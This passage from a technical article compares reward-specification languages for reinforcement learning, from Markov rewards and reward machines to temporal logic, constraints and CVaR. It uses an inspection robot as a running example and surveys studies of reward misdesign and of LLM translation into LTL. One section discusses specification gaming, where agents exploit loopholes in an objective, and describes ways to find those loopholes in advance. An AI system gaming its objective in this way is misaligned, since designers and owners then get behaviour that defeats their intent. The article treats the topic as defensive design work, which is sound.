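- If an inner function must be strictly increasing, it ranks deterministic policies exactly as the plain reward does whenever each produces a single trajectory. It can't express the either-or task, so inner functions no longer contain reward machines or LTL.
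- If an outer function of one return must be strictly increasing, it adds nothing to Markov rewards, because it never changes which of two policies scores higher.
- If functions of discounted returns must be continuous, inner and outer functions both lose the jump, so neither contains LTL or limit-average reward.
- If the designer may use only k rewards, outer functions fail on the task of using each of k + 2 actions.

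### Where constraints and caution belong

The seventeen languages don't include constrained objectives or CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, but the definitions determine roughly how their expressiveness compares. A constrained objective with one limit, with policies ranked as Skalse and Abate propose, is an outer function of two expected returns. Such objectives can express anything a Markov reward can, because a limit that every policy meets changes nothing. They can also express a threshold task that no trajectory utility can, because if the reward being maximized is always zero, all the policies that meet the limit tie.

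One limit is still not enough for the either-or task. Under any reward, the returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies meet the limit, at least one unacceptable policy does too. The unacceptable policies must tie, so both meet it, and the second reward must then separate all four policies by itself, which no Markov reward can do. If the acceptable policies fall below the limit, the first reward must separate all four by itself, which is impossible for the same reason.

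A constraint with one limit can't express the jump either. Policies tie only if they are on the same side of the limit and have the same return, so by continuity the robot that never enters the stairwell must also tie with them. Reward machines, LTL and limit-average reward can therefore each express some objectives that such constraints can't, and vice versa.

CVaR depends on the distribution of returns, so it is also no more expressive than outer functions of several returns when policies are stationary. Suppose the robot chooses a job worth 10 with probability p and otherwise earns nothing. Its CVaR at the 50 per cent level is 0 for every p up to ½, then rises to 10 at p = 1. A trajectory utility can't rank policies this way, because if p = 0 and p = ½ tied, p = 1 would have to tie with them. But when each policy produces only one trajectory, CVaR is just the return, so it can't express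 the either-or task any more than Markov rewards can.

Risk aversion through a concave utility of the return is formally an inner function, and it is strictly less expressive than trajectory utilities. For example, the square root is increasing, so it can't express the either-or task, and it can't decode trajectories from tiny differences in return.

### How far the map depends on its assumptions

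Some of the gaps between languages exist only because Subramani and colleagues compare complete orderings. The jump requires all the robots that might enter the stairwell to tie. If the owner only wants the robot that never enters to rank above the others, a reward of 1 for each step outside is enough. Likewise, a reward for success ranks every robot that succeeds at least half the time above every robot that doesn't. The three-policy limit also disappears, since policies only need to be divided into acceptable and unacceptable. The languages that failed on the "either-or", "detour", "few actions" and "all three" tasks still fail, because they can't separate the acceptable policies from the rest.

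The map also assumes a constant discount factor below 1. If the designer drops the discount and gives the robot a reward of −1 when it first enters the stairwell, the expected total reward is minus the probability that it ever enters. That probability jumps when the risk per step rises above zero, so an undiscounted Markov reward can express "never enter the stairwell" exactly. Varying the discount while keeping it below 1 doesn't help with the either-or task, because if photographing and scanning are both optimal at each site, every combination of them is optimal too. Subramani and colleagues leave discounts that depend on the transition to future work.

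The map also lets the designer write a new objective for each environment, so it doesn't show the difficulty with "always be able to return to the dock".

The restriction to stationary policies affects the map most. Subramani and colleagues note that a reward machine can give different values to two history-dependent policies with the same occupancy measure. Hesitate and Gamble are two such policies at a discount factor of 0.9.

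Now let a reward machine pay 1 when the robot leaves the Hall after staying there for at least one step. Gamble either leaves at the first step or stays forever, so it earns 0. Hesitate does it at the second step with probability ¼, at the third with probability ⅛ and so on, for an expected return of

0.9 × ¼ + 0.9² × ⅛ + 0.9³ × 1/16 + … ≈ 0.41.

No ranking based on the occupancy measure at a discount factor of 0.9 can separate the two policies. Changing the discount factor doesn't help. For any discount factor γ, a version of Gamble that stays forever with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) has the same occupancy measure as Hesitate, and the reward machine still gives this version of Gamble 0.

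So once policies may depend on history, reward machines can express some objectives that rankings of occupancy measures cannot, even though those rankings are near the top of the map and reward machines are near the bottom. Subramani and colleagues' partial table for history-dependent policies leaves open whether outer functions of expected returns can still express everything reward machines can. The same example shows that they can't, because the occupancy measure determines every expected return. This matters to anyone who uses a reward machine, because the policies it is meant to train usually depend on history in the original environment.

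Limit-average reward also needs a new definition for history-dependent policies, because the limit may not exist. A robot could spend 1 step at B, 10 at A, 100 at B, 1,000 at A and so on. The share of its time at A would keep swinging between about 9 and 91 per cent.

### Are reward machines weaker than temporal logic?

The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* ranks reward machines below LTL because it compares the sets of trajectories each language can describe.

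Subramani and colleagues compare languages by the policy rankings they can express, so it matters that a reward machine produces numbers. By this standard, neither reward machines nor LTL contains the other, because of the two, only reward machines can express the three ranks task and only LTL can express the jump.

The claim in the thesis is too strong even for sets of trajectories, because a small reward machine can check the rule "signal at every even step", which LTL can't express. The thesis also ranks reward machines as less expressive than automata that read infinite sequences. That comparison avoids the problem, because those automata can both track odd and even steps and express conditions on endless behaviour.

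## Choosing a language and checking what was written

Subramani and colleagues advise designers to know several languages and pick one for each task. Their comparison of what the languages can express leaves out how difficult learning is, so it can't settle the choice by itself. Combined with the results on learning, it supports a rough procedure for choosing.

### Start with the weakest language that works

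A designer should try a Markov reward first, because every standard algorithm accepts one. If the right reward depends on the past, she should add memory to the state and keep maximising expected return. This increases the number of states, but the algorithms and their guarantees stay the same. She should change the criterion, for example to a satisfaction probability or a limit on an average, only if memory doesn't help. If she would never give up one objective for gains in others, she should keep it out of any weighted sum, because a large enough gain in one term can make up for a loss in another.

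The table applies this to the inspection robot's eight demands.

| Demand | Weakest language that states it | Cost in learning | Cost in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach A soon | Markov reward, with the run ending at A | Lowest of the eight | The discount hides how much delay the owner accepts |
| Visit A, then B | Reward machine | About twice as many states | Low |
| Keep visiting both sites | LTL formula | No fixed amount of data is enough in every building | Short, but the order of the operators matters |
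| Never enter the stairwell | Markov penalty if some risk is acceptable, otherwise an LTL formula | Low for the penalty, as above for the formula | The size of the penalty hides the acceptable risk |
| Battery budget | A limit on an average, or memory of the energy used if the limit is daily | A price that keeps moving, or more states | Low, because the limit is in units of battery |
| Worse-served client | Max-min over two averages, or memory of both counts if each day matters | Weights that keep changing, or more states | The reader must know when the minimum applies |
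| Steady result | Exponential utility with a varying discount, or memory of the total for other utilities | Nothing extra, or many more states | Few owners can judge a value of α |
| Able to return | Markov reward in one mapped building, or a flag in the state for many buildings | Someone must compute the flag | Low, if the flag is right |

Learning also depends on how often the robot gets feedback, so graded formulas like those of Adalat and Belardinelli can be easier to learn from than true-or-false ones. Their monitors for safety conditions switch to a fixed reward of zero or less after a violation and keep it for the rest of the run, so the robot can't make up for an unsafe act by collecting rewards later.

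### One task with three demands

Suppose the owner wants the robot to keep visiting A and B forever, never enter the stairwell, and use at most 3 units of battery a day on average. Each morning the robot chooses one of three plans.

| Plan | Completes a round of A and B | Battery | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dock | no | 0 | 0 |
| Long corridor | yes | 5 | 0 |
| Shortcut past the stairwell | yes | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |

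A robot meets all three requirements if it takes the long corridor with probability 0.6 each morning and otherwise stays in the dock. It then averages exactly 3 units.

Now suppose the designer puts everything into one reward: 10 for each completed round, minus a price for each unit of battery, minus a penalty for a fall. (She already needs a reward machine to recognise a round, since a reward for each inspection could favour a robot that never leaves A.) The discount factor is 0.99 per day. A fall happens at the end of a round, and the robot earns nothing afterwards. The shortcut is then worth

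(10 − 2 × price − 0.001 × penalty) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999).

| Battery price | Fall penalty | Shortcut | Long corridor | Dock | What the best policy does wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 637 | 500 | 0 | Falls eventually, with probability 1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | −182 | 500 | 0 | Uses 5 units a day |
| 2.5 | 10,000 | −455 | −250 | 0 | Never visits either site |

The robot still takes the shortcut when the penalty is 1,000, a hundred times the reward for a round. Further tuning can't make the wanted policy the only best one. The wanted policy's return is always 0.6 times the return from using the long corridor every day, so it lies between that return and the 0 from staying at the dock. With a weight of exactly 2 on the budgeted quantity, all three policies tie, so the robot may exceed the budget or never go out.

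If the state records the date, the designer can reward rounds on only three days in every five. This works only because she has already calculated the schedule by hand. If the battery ages and a round starts to take 6 units, the same reward produces a robot that uses 3.6 units a day.

The combined form keeps the three demands apart:

maximise the expected discounted number of rounds, subject to

- P(always eventually at A, and always eventually at B, and always not in the stairwell) = 1, and
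- average expected battery use ≤ 3 units a day.

With a map, the designer can solve this in steps.

1. Combine the building with the formula's automaton, and find the states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. The answer depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.
2. Delete every action that might lead out of those states. This removes the shortcut, and would do so even if the risk were one in a billion.
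3. Solve the linear program for the battery budget with the actions that remain. The answer is the long corridor with probability 0.6.

The objective has to include the number of rounds. Otherwise, a robot that makes one round a year satisfies the formula and stays far below the budget. The robot here keeps making rounds because each one earns a reward. If the owner rewarded time in the dock instead, the robot would do better the less often it went out, and no stationary policy would be best.

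The budget needs to be defined carefully if no policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, because a robot that has fallen down the stairs uses no battery and lowers the average. If one robot in ten falls on its first trip, the other nine can use 3.33 units each and the fleet will still average about 3. The owner probably meant 3 units for each robot that is still working.

Without a map, no fixed amount of training data guarantees a nearly optimal policy for the formula. The designer can still test the finished policy for a fixed period. If the robot goes 3,000 days without a fall, she can be 95 per cent confident that the risk of a fall is below about one in 1,000 per day, assuming the risk is the same every day. A robot that always took the shortcut would have a 5 per cent chance of passing this test.

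No test can confirm that something will never happen. The monitors that Donnelly and colleagues use give one of four verdicts on a run: true, false, currently true or currently false, where "currently" means that later events could still change the verdict. The rule "never enter the stairwell" is at best currently true as long as the robot can still reach the stairwell.

### How experts get rewards wrong

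Designers mostly write rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that described their process had adjusted a weighted sum until they liked the resulting behaviour. Of the ten papers it examined closely, only one fully described the reward function, discount factor, end conditions and length of a time step.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Each expert chose a learning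 algorithm, its settings and a reward function.

For 53 per cent of the experts, the optimal policy under their reward departed significantly from what they wanted. Booth and colleagues found that experts typically rated each state and action in isolation, but the algorithm adds the ratings up. Suppose an expert gives 1 for being fed, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. This order is sensible, but if the food is six steps from the water, an agent that goes back and forth is fed only about a third of the time and earns roughly 0.63 per step. An agent that never eats, and instead stays at the water and keeps drinking, earns at least 0.72 per step.

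In the same study, 68 per cent of the experts had overfit their reward to the algorithm or settings they were using. Booth and colleagues also ranked thousands of reward functions in simulation by how well agents learned from them, and the rankings were largely uncorrelated across discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence that a reward specifies the task correctly.

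### How people misread formulas

Temporal logic avoids the problem of adding up ratings, but people make other mistakes with it. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate short statements between English and LTL. They had used answers from 90 earlier students to find the most revealing questions.

| Group | Wrong when writing LTL | Wrong when reading LTL |
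|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

In every group, the most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". For example, if a robot should stay in the dock for good once an alarm sounds, the correct formula is "always (if there is an alarm, then always in the dock)". Without the inner "always", the formula allows the robot to leave as soon as the alarm stops. Many students, including nine of the 11 who explained their reasoning, also wrongly thought that "x until y" holds even if y never happens.

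Some of these errors came from ambiguous questions. Of the 285 formulas the larger group of students wrote, 18 fitted a different but reasonable reading of the English. The researchers' lower error rate may partly reflect clearer wording, since Greenman and colleagues had revised some questions before the researchers answered them.

Another common mistake was to write "(always red) until not red" for a light that stays red for a while and then changes. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but by the standard definition of "until" it is true in one case, when the light is not red at the first step, because the left-hand side then doesn't have to hold. The formula still doesn't describe the intended behavior, but a program that only checks whether some trajectory satisfies it would accept it.

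*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can check a specification that someone else has written. Each of 62 participants judged 30 formulas in signal temporal logic for a game of capture the flag on a grid. For each formula, they had to say whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some plan that satisfied it could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the formulas were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were wrong more often than right about formulas that allowed a loss. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

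Translating the symbols into English or drawing the formula as a decision tree made no significant difference to how well people did, though they preferred the English version. The task was new to everyone and harder than judging a single trajectory, so the results may not apply to engineers who check formulas every day. Still, Siu and colleagues looked for papers claiming that such formulas are easy for people to interpret, and none of the 25 relevant ones had tested the claim on people other than their authors.

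They suggest asking people to choose between several specifications, and showing example runs next to each formula. A designer can combine the two ideas by having a program find a trajectory that satisfies only one of two candidate formulas. She then asks the owner, who doesn't need to read either formula, whether that trajectory is acceptable.

### Formulas and machines written by language models

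A language model can write the formula from an English instruction, but reported error rates vary widely. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o produced a formula equivalent to the correct one 8.3 per cent of the time, or 14.7 per cent after seeing five examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 15.4 per cent and the paper's own system 27.8 per cent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were well behind the leading models by the time the paper appeared, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

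*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports near-perfect results on most of its requirements. The models it tested did well when a requirement had a clear trigger, response and time span, including one requirement that the researchers had rated hard. But for another requirement, the models often swapped the "if" and "then" parts. With this mistake, "if the alarm sounds, go to the dock" would become "if in the dock, the alarm has sounded", which forbids the robot to charge when no alarm has sounded and allows it to ignore every alarm.

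The kind of mistake a model makes matters as much as its error rate. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, GPT-4o's formulas were often grammatical but used event names that did not exist in the given context. Examples raised the share of grammatical formulas from 67 to 78 per cent but improved their meaning much less. *LTLGuard* (2026) improved small models' formulas by restricting the output to valid grammar and providing relevant examples. The gains were largest for models with the least knowledge of LTL.

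*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success fell with the size of the formula, the nesting depth of its temporal operators, and the number of states in its automaton. The length of the English text predicted success less reliably. A designer can therefore ask for several short formulas and join them herself, although this doesn't help with a single deeply nested requirement.

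Test sets have also made translation systems look better than they are. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) introduced a benchmark with example trajectories for each formula, and it exposed significant weaknesses in systems that had seemed reliable. The benchmark itself contains only 43 logical templates.

Other systems write reward machines. *ARM-FM* (2025) prompts a model repeatedly to build the machine, the code that detects events and a plain-language instruction for each machine state. It reports that the machines are easy to interpret and modify, but given the results of Siu and colleagues, this should be tested on people who didn't build the system. In *RM-VLM* (2026), a language model writes the events and the machine, and a vision model marks when each event happens in recorded episodes. The vision model makes mistakes, so a correct machine can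 still give the wrong rewards.

### Checks before training

Whoever writes the objective, the designer can compare its ranking of a few hand-made policies with her own. For the robot with three demands, she might rank the wanted policy first, then the long corridor every day, the dock and the shortcut. With a battery penalty of 1 and a fall penalty of 1,000, the objective reverses four of the six pairs. Raising the fall penalty to 10,000 leaves only one pair reversed, but that pair is her top two policies, so the robot still exceeds its budget. The designer therefore needs to look at which pairs are reversed as well as how many.

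*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns this comparison into a metric and warns that the result is unreliable if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. The designer should therefore write down her ranking before seeing the scores.

The designer should then look for trajectories that satisfy the specification but defeat its purpose. DeepMind (2020) calls behaviour that exploits these loopholes "specification gaming", and attributes it to the task specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A better learner may find more loopholes. The designer can search for them in advance by adding a behaviour she doesn't want to the formula and asking a solver for a trajectory that satisfies both. For example, many trajectories satisfy "keep visiting both sites, and spend a thousand steps in the dock between visits". Many also satisfy "keep visiting both sites,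 and never stay at either for more than one step", if the label "at A" becomes true as soon as the robot crosses the threshold.

A formula can also be true only because its condition never occurs. "Always, if the alarm sounds, go to the dock" is true of every trajectory without an alarm. If the writer has misspelt the alarm's label, or a language model has invented one, the condition never holds and every policy gets a perfect score. To test for this, the designer can check whether any trajectory in the building both satisfies the formula and contains an alarm. She can then replace each part of the formula in turn with "true" or "false". If the formula's truth value stays the same on every possible trajectory, that part has no effect.

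A contradictory formula gives every policy a score of 0, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) provides an automatic test for contradictions in requirements with time limits. A formula can pass that test and still be impossible to satisfy in a particular building, so the designer should repeat the check with the map included.

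Finally, she should change the environment and check the objective again. Suppose someone fits a railing that cuts the risk on the shortcut to one in 10,000. With a battery penalty of 1 and a fall penalty of 10,000, the shortcut's value rises from −182 to 693, above the long corridor's 500. The robot then switches from the long corridor to the shortcut, so its behaviour becomes more dangerous even though the railing has made the shortcut safer. The formula would still forbid the shortcut.

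In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environments she had in mind when she wrote it. The agent then plans cautiously in environments she did not anticipate.

Designers may find it hard to guess which environments to try. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested a method that picks environments for the designer to examine, and it did better than choosing environments at random or choosing ones that looked difficult. In one case, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. The experiments used a simulated designer, so they don't show how well real people would use the suggestions.

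### When the objective comes from human feedback

A designer may prefer to learn the objective from people's judgements of the robot's behaviour. Subramani and colleagues point out that many such methods train a model that takes a single transition and outputs a number. Such a model is a Markov reward, so it has all the limits of Markov rewards.

Suppose people comparing policies in the either-or task always say, correctly, that photographing one site and scanning the other (PS or SP) is better than using the same method at both (PP or SS). No Markov reward ranks both PS above PP and SP above SS. The other two comparisons, PS above SS and SP above PP, conflict in the same way, so the model can get at most two of the four right. With equal numbers of each comparison, the usual logistic training method gives all four policies the same return, and more labels would only make it converge to that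 result more precisely.

A larger network doesn't help unless it also receives more information, such as the method the robot used at the previous site. So the advice to add memory first also applies to learned objectives.

The questions also have to match the demand. Suppose the owner wants the lower of the two clients' average service levels to be high. If people compare only single days on which one client gets everything, they will call those days equally good, and we can't tell from their answers that she prefers choosing the client by coin toss to serving the same client every day. They need to compare policies or large batches of runs.

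Subramani and colleagues describe existing methods for learning objectives in other languages as preliminary. They cite Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) on reward machines, Neider and Gavran (2018) on LTL formulas and Wu and colleagues (2023) on limit-average rewards. Krug and Neider's learned machine has to fit every stored trajectory, so if human labels replaced the correct rewards, one mistaken label could add meaningless states.

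Labelled runs may also be too short to determine a formula about endless behaviour. If no labelled run lasts ten years, the labels fit "keep visiting both sites for ever" and "keep visiting both sites for ten years" equally well, so someone has to choose between them.

When a task has several demands, the designer can specify some directly and learn only the rest from feedback. She can write the ban on the stairwell as a formula, measure battery use, and ask people only about what is hard to define, such as whether an inspection was thorough. The learned reward then covers one term of the objective, and an error in it can't override the ban on the stairwell.
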